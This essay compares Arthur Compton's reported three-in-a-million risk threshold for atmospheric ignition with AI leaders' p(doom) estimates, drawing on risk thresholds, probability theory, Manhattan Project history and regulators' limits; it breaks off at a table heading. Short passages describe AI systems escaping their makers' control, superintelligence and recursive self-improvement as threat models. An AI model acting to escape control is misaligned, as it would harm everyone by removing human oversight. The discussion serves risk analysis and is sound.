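# Compton's three-in-a-million threshold and AI leaders' stated probabilities of catastrophe

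## What a risk threshold is and what a stated probability is

The American physicist Arthur Compton was a leader of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with him in which, by her account, he said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million (0.0003 per cent). Some leaders of AI companies now give much larger figures for the danger of their own technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People compare the numbers because both come from insiders judging whether their own project might ruin the world. Amodei's figures are about 33,000 to 83,000 times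 higher than Compton's reported limit.

Three in a million is the highest risk Compton would accept, while ten to 25 per cent is an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. They differ as a speed limit differs from a speedometer reading, and those can be compared as long as both are in the same units. It is less clear that the units match here, because Compton was talking about one weapon and one outcome, while an AI executive's figure usually covers a whole technology, several possible disasters and an unspecified number of years.

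### Thresholds and the decisions they govern

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm at which a decision-maker will still go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an AI company will accept. A threshold must state both the probability and the harm, so "one in a thousand" is not a threshold unless the event is also specified.

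A threshold matters only for a go/no-go decision, in which someone applies a criterion to decide whether to start, continue, release or stop something. Koessler and colleagues describe the usual routine in other industries. The organisation estimates the risk and compares it with the threshold, and if the estimate is too high, it adds safety measures and estimates again. Fixing the threshold beforehand matters because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to judge whatever risk it has estimated acceptable. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to understate the risk. One partial remedy is to make the threshold precise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on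 a model.

In AI, the two decisions that come up most are whether to begin a large training run and whether to release the resulting model. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A program repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does well on its training material. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, this can use many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Release, or deployment, means letting other people use the model, through an app, through a paid connection for software developers, or by publishing the model itself for anyone to copy.

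Before a company releases a model, there is a period when only its staff can use it. Withholding release removes most of the danger that criminals will misuse the model, unless they steal it. But it is a late safeguard against the model escaping its makers' control, because the model has already been running on the company's computers.

Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have risk thresholds. Those that had published limits used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger extra safeguards or a halt, with no probability of harm attached. As an example of a decision that a risk threshold might govern, the paper describes a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help. This increase is a marginal risk, meaning the risk an action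 adds to what would exist without it. A company can believe that its own marginal risk is small while believing that the total risk from AI is very large.

### What people mean by an AI catastrophe

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

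Extinction is the clearest of these outcomes. Mass death short of extinction, such as an engineered disease killing a tenth of the world's population, would be an enormous disaster, but the survivors could in principle recover. Permanent loss of control is harder to picture. It means that AI systems determine what happens instead of people, and that people cannot reverse this, though many or all of them might still be alive. Someone who counts all of these as doom must give a probability at least as high as for extinction alone, and may well give a much higher one without being more pessimistic than someone who counts only extinction.

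Experts generally describe two ways such outcomes could happen. People could use powerful AI as a weapon or to help make one, or they could lose control of the AI itself. Fears about losing control centre on superintelligence, a theoretical AI system that would surpass people at practically every intellectual task. One way researchers think it might arise is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can follow or check the results. People who think superintelligence is impossible, or a century away, will naturally give a low p(doom), so much of any disagreement over these numbers may be about how far the technology will go.

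### Frequencies and credences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes several concepts of probability, including a physical one, which applies to systems in the world regardless of what anyone thinks, and a person's degree of confidence.

A fair die illustrates the physical concept of probability. The chance of a six is one in six. Anyone can calculate this from the die's symmetry and check it by rolling the die six thousand times, which should give roughly a thousand sixes. When they can, engineers and insurers use frequencies of this kind, based on counts of engine failures or house fires.

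Suppose a woman on her way to the airport thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she left the oven on. Her number is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It describes the state of her evidence and was not calculated from a long series of such mornings. The oven is already either on or off, and if a neighbour looks through the kitchen window, her one in ten will become zero or one, though nothing about the oven has changed. Her credence can still be a good reason to ring the neighbour.

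The probabilities that AI leaders state are credences, or degrees of belief. Nobody has observed civilisations building superintelligence, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, has put the figure at 10 to 20 per cent, and Axios also quotes him as saying that anyone who makes such estimates is "really just making a wild guess". The two statements are compatible because he is expressing a gut feeling as a number and does not claim to have measured anything.

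People disagree about how much such guesses are worth. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the journalist Tim Harford (2026) compares them with the standards of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing expert forecasts. Tetlock ties each forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline, and waits. With many forecasts, he can check whether the things a person called 30 per cent likely happened about 30 per cent of the time. Such checks are why a weather forecaster's "30 per cent chance of rain" deserves more trust than a stranger's. As Harford points out, the method does not suit a forecast that everyone will die. If the forecast comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and if the deadline passes harmlessly, that is roughly what a person who said 10 per cent expected anyway.

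So there is no good way to show that someone who says 1 per cent is better calibrated than someone who says 50. The argument for stating a number anyway is that companies have to make decisions regardless. A company that starts a training run acts as if the risk were tolerable, whether or not anyone there has written down a figure, and a written figure at least gives other people a specific claim to dispute. A rough figure can also be enough for a comparison with Compton's threshold. If someone's 10 per cent were too high by a factor of a hundred, the corrected figure would still be more than three hundred times the threshold. When the gap is this large, imprecision in the guess is a smaller problem than vagueness about what it refers to.

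### Outcome, period and conditions

A forecast of "a 20 per cent chance of rain" is useful only to someone who knows the place and time it covers. Similarly, a stated probability of catastrophe means little without a specified outcome, period and set of conditions.

Most of the well-known AI probabilities lack a defined outcome, a deadline, or both. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Amodei's upper figure as a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", a candid phrase that could cover many outcomes. In the same article, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Hubinger gives an outcome and a deadline, so readers know what he is claiming even if they think he is badly wrong.

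The annual risk implied by a stated probability depends on the period it covers. If the risk is constant from year to year, 10 per cent over a decade is a little over 1 per cent a year, and 10 per cent over a century is about 0.1 per cent a year. Two people who both say "10 per cent" but have different periods in mind can therefore differ tenfold in their estimates of next year's risk.

Conditions are the subtlest of the three. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The formal definition divides the chance of both happening by the chance of the condition:

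P(A given B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B)

The probability that a die shows a one is 1/6, but the probability that it shows a one given that it shows an odd number is (1/6) ÷ (1/2), or 1/3. Similarly, a researcher might think there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20 per cent chance that catastrophe follows if someone does. She would say 20 per cent if asked for the chance of catastrophe if we build superintelligence, but 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.2) if asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, assuming superintelligence is the only route to one. Newspapers could report either number as her p(doom), though her beliefs are the same in both cases.

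Some warnings are mainly conditional. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, meaning better methods of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. If that happens, he wrote, most people could die. Axios reasonably quotes both sentences as examples of alarm, but neither is a forecast that anyone will build superintelligence that way. Other conditions are unstated. An estimate may assume that governments do nothing, or that they intervene as the danger becomes clear. A speaker who hopes to prompt intervention has a reason to give the estimate that assumes none.

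### Expected deaths

To compare a small chance of a large disaster with a larger chance of a small one, risk analysts multiply:

expected deaths = probability of the event × number of people it would kill

If a dam above a town of 20,000 people has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a collapse that would kill everyone there, the expected deaths are 20,000 ÷ 10,000, or two a year. In any given year the dam will kill either nobody or the whole town, so the figure is an average over the possibilities. It lets a council weigh repairs to the dam against, say, fixing a road junction that kills two people every year.

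*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' published safety policies. One of its criteria is that a policy should express the risk it tolerates as severity multiplied by probability, with a number for each.

The measure treats the dam and the junction as equally bad, though many people would say that losing an entire town is worse than the same number of deaths spread over ten thousand years. It also counts only deaths, so a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would register as zero expected deaths, although many of the people who worry about AI would consider it doom.

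### Risks that repeat

A risk that is acceptable once may not be acceptable as a habit. Suppose an activity carries a probability p of disaster each time, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one attempt safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one disaster is

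1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of disaster (p), ten attempts carry a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one disaster and a hundred carry a 63 per cent chance. When the total risk is small, multiplying the number of attempts (n) by p gives a close approximation. For a hundred attempts together to stay within three in a million, each could therefore carry a risk of at most about three in a hundred million.

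Physicists have made this mistake. Around 2000, Dar and colleagues examined whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. They argued from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 2 × 10^-8, or one in fifty million, over the machine's planned ten years, and remarked that it would therefore be safe to run it for 500 million years. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this does not follow. Five hundred million years is fifty million ten-year runs, and at one in fifty million each, the formula above gives a total risk of about 63 per cent. Kent also cautioned that the original number was an upper bound and that the true risk could be anywhere below it. The 63 per cent is therefore also an upper bound, not a forecast.

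The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and this assumption often fails for credences. Suppose a forager thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a kind of mushroom is deadly, and eats one every day for a hundred days. Her chance of dying is 1 per cent, not the 63 per cent the formula gives, because all hundred meals depend on the same unknown fact. Either the mushroom is deadly and the first one kills her, or it is harmless every time.

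AI companies train and release one model after another, and how the risk accumulates depends on where it comes from. If each release gives some criminal a new chance to do terrible harm, the risk builds up roughly as the formula describes. If the risk depends on a fact common to all the releases, such as whether current safety methods work at all on systems smarter than people, it is more like the risk from the mushroom. One large difference is that the forager eats the same species every day, while each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a safe release is weaker evidence about the next one.

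## Compton's reported threshold of three in a million

### Teller's question

In 1942 a group of physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, was working out whether an atomic bomb was possible. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico; Hans Bethe, an authority on the nuclear reactions that power the stars; and Edward Teller, who was already thinking about a much more powerful weapon.

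An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller's bigger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, would work by fusion, in which light nuclei join and release far more energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which in practice requires a very high temperature. The plan was to reach that temperature by setting off a fission bomb beside a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller then realized that the fission bomb would also heat the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse too. If the energy from each fusion heated the nearby air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

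Bethe described what happened next to a science journalist in 1991, and *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) contains the transcript. Oppenheimer "got quite excited", called it a terrible possibility, and went to tell Compton, his superior at the time. Bethe stayed behind, checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe said that Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he came back.

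Compton remembered a more dramatic episode, which Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells. Oppenheimer telephoned him at a lakeside house in Michigan, where Compton was on holiday with his wife and son, and then made the long journey there by train. Compton drove him to the lake so they could talk in secret. Oppenheimer was worried about the hydrogen in the sea as well as the nitrogen in the air. They decided that the work had to continue, because German physicists might be building the same weapon, and that the theorists should meanwhile try to establish how large the danger was.

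This meeting almost certainly took place in 1942, although Nautilus dates it to July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos. Bethe placed the journey after Teller raised his question and before Bethe answered it, and Teller raised it at Berkeley, before the Los Alamos laboratory opened. Bethe had talked Oppenheimer out of his fear in 1942, so Oppenheimer had no reason to make the trip in 1943. By then he was also running Los Alamos, so Compton was no longer his superior.

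Compton's memory of the physics was also a little off. Nautilus calls it odd that his account seems at first to present nuclear fusion as a new discovery by the bomb scientists, since physicists had demonstrated it in a particle accelerator in 1932. He may have meant only that they had just thought of using it in a bomb. He was recalling a conversation from more than a decade earlier.

### Buck's article

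The Nobel Prize-winning novelist Pearl Buck published "The bomb – the end of the world?" in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the relevant passages, much of them dialogue. Compton explains that the bomb might have exploded the ocean or the air, Buck says that the Earth would be vaporised, and he agrees. He tells her it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

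The number appears towards the end, in Buck's summary of what Compton told her, not in a direct quotation. By her account, he would not proceed if calculation proved that the chances of vaporising the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million". She continues, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", and so the project went on.

Buck's first sentence is about Compton's risk threshold, and the second is about an estimate of the danger. Either claim could be true without the other, and most of the later argument over the number concerns the estimate. It is suspicious that the estimate falls just under the threshold, because a real calculation of such a remote event could have come out anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. Most likely, Compton or Buck had only one number in mind and used it for both.

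The threshold is also in some tension with Compton's words about slavery. Taken literally, preferring life under the Nazis to a chance of ending mankind means accepting no risk at all. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, an online discussion of the episode, includes Buck's retelling, in which Compton says that work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of catastrophe. But someone can say "no chance" to mean "no chance worth worrying about", then give a tiny number when asked how small that is.

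Later writers have often garbled the figure. Horgan, for example, writes that Compton put the odds at slightly less than "one in three million". Three in one million is one in about 333,000. One in three million is nine times smaller:

(3 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 3,000,000) = 9

The slip makes Compton look nine times more cautious than he does in Buck's account. The 10 per cent at the low end of Amodei's range is 300,000 times the garbled figure, but about 33,000 times the correct one.

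Compton had also told the story himself in *Atomic Quest*, his 1956 account of the wartime project. Nautilus notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat the book almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. That is a fair doubt about Buck's methods, but if she copied the quotations from the book, they are at least Compton's own words. The three-in-a-million figure has less support, because the people who repeat it, including Nautilus and Kent, cite Buck's article rather than the book.

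### The calculation and its date

When people ask which calculation Buck had in mind, the usual answer is "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller with the reference number LA-602. Its method is a kind of bookkeeping. In a pocket of extremely hot air, fusion adds energy. At the same time the fast-moving electrons give off energy as radiation, and since air is transparent to that radiation, most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses. Konopinski and his colleagues therefore worked out a safety factor:

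safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy produced

Above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies. Below 1, it spreads.

Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst. For instance, they supposed that two nitrogen nuclei would react almost every time they touched, although the nearest available measurements, of other particles striking nitrogen, suggested that reactions would be far less likely. They also supposed that every reaction would release about as much energy as the most dangerous of the common ones.

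Even on these assumptions the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it shrank as the air got hotter and was only about 1.6 at its lowest. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, says in a note that Horgan printed that the three physicists found this uncomfortably low, given the uncertainties. But as he reads the report, the temperature at that point is many tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit or more, compared with tens of millions at the centre of the Sun. A fission bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material to heat a large enough ball of air that far. A ball of that size would also lose energy in another way, because the radiation collides with electrons on its way out and carries off more of their energy. This process is called Compton scattering, and Compton won his Nobel Prize for discovering it.

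A safety factor of 1.6 does not by itself determine the probability of failure, which also depends on how accurately the factor is known. Suppose a lift cable is rated to hold 1,600 kilograms and carries 1,000. If the manufacturer has tested the cable and knows its strength to within 1 per cent, the chance that it snaps is negligible. If the rating is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of three, the lift is too dangerous to use.

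To get a probability from LA-602, one would have to estimate how likely it was that the true reaction rate exceeded the already exaggerated one by more than 60 per cent, and then how likely it was that a bomb could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. Kent found nothing in the report resembling a risk estimate, nor any result from which to derive one. The closest it comes is a remark near the end about a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. The physicists added that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence poor. Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, calls this ending less secure than one might like, considering that its readers were planning bombs thousands of times more powerful than the first.

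LA-602 cannot be the calculation that let the project continue, because it is dated 14 August 1946. That is thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, on 16 July 1945. A passage in *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* puts the report six months before the test, which is a common mistake.

There is little evidence of what existed on paper before Trinity. Bethe did a calculation in 1942, and Restricted Data mentions an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, which Wellerstein has seen cited but has never seen. He thinks the reasoning before the test was probably similar to LA-602 but isn't sure it was the same. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that he thought the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists'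 conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was playing up the old uncertainty to make his new confidence sound better, but Teller was one of the people who knew the calculations best.

How shaky they seemed at the time is disputed. The blog Future and Cosmos (2018) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. Wellerstein doesn't agree with all of Ellsberg's argument, but he thinks it shows that the idea was harder to dismiss in 1945 than Bethe later suggested. Before Trinity, Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico, which those present understood as a joke. But the worry was real enough that when James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer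 than he had expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The physicists' rebuttals

Bethe had been trying to reassure the public since just after the war. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that any possibility of igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In March 1946 he wrote an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that analyzed the question for general readers.

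Bethe (1946) compared conditions around an exploding bomb with those inside stars. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to only about a million degrees, because its casing and other inert parts absorb much of the energy. The centre of an ordinary star is at about twenty million degrees. Even there, the reactions between hydrogen and carbon take millions of years to use up the carbon, which is at least a hundred trillion (10^14) times slower than an explosion. Stars can burn this slowly only because they are so big that their heat takes a very long time to escape. A small hot patch of sea would lose its heat to the surrounding water almost at once. Bethe concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins" and that planned improvements probably would be too, but he wrote that a detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

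The argument resumed in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the same magazine, citing the three-in-a-million figure from Buck. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Over thirty years, his wording had changed from "extremely unlikely" to "impossible". Better data explain part of the change. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was also exasperated with the subject after Dudley's article and inclined to play down how much effort and worry there had been.

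Dudley had wanted somebody to redo the calculations on modern computers, and the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, did so within weeks. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the laboratory's director to an official in Washington, reported the results. The Livermore team deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a runaway reaction. For the atmosphere, they assumed a 375-megaton bomb and made nitrogen nuclei, at high energies, five times as likely to react as they would be if they reacted whenever they touched. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the bomb. For the ocean, they assumed a 500-megaton source and water with more than a hundred times the real amount of deuterium, the most reactive ingredient. Once the first burst of heat had gone, fusion in the water added 0.006 per cent. Even a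 sea of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen, fell far short of sustaining the reaction.

Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible" for either the air or the sea. Four years later, two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published an analysis of what ignition would require. According to Restricted Data's summary, igniting the ocean would take twenty times its present deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

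Compton's number still puzzled Kent, and in April 2000 he asked Bethe about it through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe answered that LA-602 was definitive and did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

That last phrase shows which of Buck's claims Bethe was attacking. Bethe and the Livermore calculations leave little doubt that three in a million was far too large as an estimate of the danger, but they have no bearing on how much danger Compton would have accepted.

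### The case that Compton said it

Nothing in the physics produces three in a million, so the number's credibility depends on whether Compton really gave it to Buck. Kent thinks he did because, as far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct the article. If Buck had simply misunderstood him, a correction would have been easy. And if the statement didn't reflect his views, he had every reason to disown it, since it made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports that Compton lived until 1962, three years after the article appeared, and was still giving lectures in the month before he died, so illness does not explain his silence.

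The strength of this evidence depends on how likely Compton was to object to a false report. If someone starts with even odds that Buck got the number right, and thinks a misquoted Compton would have had a 50 per cent chance of complaining in public, his silence raises the probability that she was right from one half to two thirds. If complaint was 90 per cent likely, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. There are reasons to prefer the weaker inference. Kent himself notes that the article caused no controversy, so Compton had little reason to respond. Compton may also have thought the number was roughly what he meant and not worth correcting. It could equally have been a casual illustration that Buck wrote up as a rule.

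Bethe gave two incompatible explanations. According to Nautilus, he felt that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. But he told Kent that Compton had made the number up. He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's much better ones, so the possibility was "still spooking" him in 1959. If that is right, Compton went through the war believing that there was some small chance of ending the world, and that the people who understood it had judged it small enough. Asked years later how small, he might well have made up a number. This fits the known facts better than a misunderstanding does, and it explains how a distinguished physicist could attach a probability to something his colleagues had shown could not happen.

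Buck reported a threshold of about three in a million, and Compton probably meant it. The claim that Manhattan Project scientists calculated the risk at three in a million, or just under it, is wrong. There is also no good evidence that the number guided any decision at the time. Buck's article appeared fourteen years after Trinity, and Compton may have worked out the threshold in hindsight. Max Tegmark, the physicist who named the "Compton constant" after him, and others can reasonably cite the episode as a precedent for AI if they treat it as one participant's view of how much risk was tolerable.

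### The size of the risk

Compton's threshold sounds tiny. For one person it is, being of the same order as the chance of dying in a single parachute jump, as AI Impacts observes. But the whole world would have been making the jump. In 1945 there were about 2.3 billion people, so the expected deaths at the threshold were

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

or roughly 7,000. At the misquoted one in three million they would have been fewer than 800. As with the dam, the figure is an average: either everyone would have died, or no one.

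The sum leaves out everyone born since. AI Impacts cites estimates of between 10^13 and 10^54 future people, and even at the lowest estimate, the expected loss at Compton's threshold would be 30 million lives. Kent calculated a limit for particle colliders that is many orders of magnitude stricter than Compton's.

The benefit Compton expected in return also matters. Kent takes the threshold to be the highest risk acceptable for the sake of the Allied effort to develop atomic weapons during the war, and a German bomb was frightening enough that some risk might have seemed worth taking to forestall one. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, which removed that reason. It is unclear from Buck's account whether Compton would have accepted three in a million to beat Japan, which had no comparable bomb programme.

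The threshold also seems to apply to one explosion, since Buck refers to "the atomic explosion" in the singular. Further explosions would not simply have added to the risk, because the laws of physics either allow atmospheric ignition or they don't. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* includes the argument that one explosion would therefore settle the matter for good. That holds for bombs of the same kind, but a much hotter or larger bomb tests conditions that the earlier ones never reached. This is presumably why Teller, before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to rework the problem from first principles. They reached essentially the same conclusion as LA-602.

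Almost none of the 2.3 billion had any say. AI Impacts judges that a fairly small number of scientists and officials assessed the risk and decided how to handle it, under wartime secrecy. It quotes one scientist's complaint that the worry "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", after which officials kept noticing it and sending the question back down. Percy Bridgman, a physicist and Nobel laureate from outside this circle, took a stricter line than Compton. He wrote to Bethe in early 1946, when the Navy was preparing to explode an atomic bomb under water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked exceedingly weak to an outsider. According to Restricted Data, he was less afraid that the sea would burn than that the public would one day discover how flimsy the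 case for safety had been and turn against science altogether. The letter went up to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but it is not clear that it changed anything.

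## How Adrian Kent and safety regulators set tolerable risk

Compton and Bridgman each gave a personal opinion about how much risk to the planet was too much. Regulators of factories, reactors, aircraft and dams answer a similar question about smaller disasters and publish their limits. By those limits, a three-in-a-million risk is ordinary for one person but far too high to impose on everybody at once.

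### The risk to one person

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes a chance of death below one in a million per person per year as broadly acceptable. A risk imposed on the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year, and a risk to workers is unacceptable above one in 1,000. Between these limits, people may run a risk for the sake of its benefits, as long as whoever creates it has made it as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it was worth. In 2024 HSE's website still presented this as the approach its inspectors use.

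If Compton's threshold is read as one person's risk over one year, it is three times the broadly acceptable level and about a thirtieth of the limit for the public. Regulators could allow a chemical works to expose each of its neighbours to that much risk if the works brought enough benefit and took proper precautions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sets its safety goals relative to other risks. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should not exceed 0.1 per cent of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. The equivalent goal for cancer is 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the accident goal is one in two million a year, and Compton's threshold is six times higher. The goals are in a policy statement, not a regulation,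 but they have influenced the rules the agency enforces.

The British limits are not rigid either. HSE calls them guidelines for use with common sense and admits that the upper ones "rarely bite". Construction, for instance, killed about one worker in 21,000 in 1999–2000. Gas accidents killed about one member of the public in 1.5 million a year, which is inside the broadly acceptable region, but inspectors still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks. HSE also believes that society rules out some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Bridgman had made much the same point to Bethe in 1946.

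### Larger accidents, lower limits

A limit on individual risk does not reflect how many people die together, and neither did the expected deaths for the dam and the road junction. Regulators who worry about large accidents therefore add a rule that lowers the permitted frequency of an accident as its harm grows.

In aviation, the tolerable probability of a failure depends on how bad it would be. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for designers of airliner systems, allows a failure that slightly adds to the crew's workload about once in a thousand flight hours. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers must have a probability of about one in ten million per flight hour or less. For a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, the limit is one in a billion (10^-9).

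That famous number began as a rough calculation by British regulators in the Concorde era. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a target of one in ten million for all system failures together. Checking that total for a real aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that there were at most a hundred ways for the systems to cause a catastrophe, and gave each way a hundredth of the total:

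10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

One in a billion per flight hour is therefore the limit for each kind of failure, not the chance that an airliner crashes. If all hundred kinds of failure were exactly at their limits, an aircraft would reach a three-in-a-million risk of crashing after thirty hours of flying, the same risk that Compton's threshold allowed for the destruction of the Earth.

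The FAA does not let designers rely on calculated probabilities alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable it is, and the agency does not accept a calculated one-in-a-billion chance if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also says that the figures are not its goals for accident rates.

Other regulators base their limits on how many people an accident could kill. HSE regards the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to people living nearby that remained after some improvements to be just tolerable.

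The Bureau of Reclamation, an American agency responsible for 360 dams and dikes, uses a sliding scale. Under its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), a dam whose failure would kill up to ten people can have an annual failure probability of one in 10,000 before the case for action starts to grow. Beyond ten deaths, the threshold falls in proportion, to one in 100,000 at a hundred deaths and one in a million at a thousand. Over this range, the threshold always corresponds to one expected death per thousand years.

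The sliding scale stops at one in a million, so a dam that would kill 100,000 people has the same threshold as one that would kill a thousand.

### A limit for an accident that kills everyone

Kent asked what ordinary safety policy implies for an accident with no survivors. He took up the question because of the Brookhaven collider, which some people feared might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of strange matter that would absorb the nuclei it met until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and used this to derive upper bounds on the risk. One group, Busza and colleagues, at first said a bound of one in 5,000 left a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and then declined to say what bound would be acceptable.

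Kent argues that if the only assurance is that a risk is no higher than some number, a cautious person should ask whether they would go ahead if it were exactly that number. He then multiplies the probability by the world's population, about six billion at the time, to get the expected deaths. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10^-8 allows up to 120 expected deaths. To keep expected deaths below one, the probability has to be below 1.6 × 10^-10.

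Kent argues that a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 120 expected deaths, is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. His reason is that rational people are normally risk averse, meaning that they dislike a gamble at least as much as the certainty of its average loss. That is why they buy insurance although the odds favour the insurer. He thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and he guessed that most people would tolerate ten certain deaths at most.

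For a firmer starting point he turned to the UK National Radiological Protection Board's policy on burying nuclear waste. The board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people, and he took five as representative. Scaling up to six billion gives

(10^-6 × 5) ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 per year

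or one in a million billion. Since this assumes no extra aversion to large disasters, he argued that the acceptable risk should be well below it.

The limit would be ten times looser if the calculation started from the board's absolute ceiling of one in 100,000 a year. The assumption of five deaths is weaker, because the board had limited the risk to each person in the most exposed group, which could contain anything from a few people to a few hundred. If an accident killed 300, the limit for the world would be about 5 × 10^-14.

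Extending the limits for factories and dams in the same way gives looser limits, though neither regulator proposes doing this. HSE warns that its rule may not suit even a burst dam, and the Bureau of Reclamation makes no claim about what society should accept.

| Starting limit | Expected deaths a year | Limit per year, counting 6 billion deaths | Limit per year, counting 10^17 future lives |
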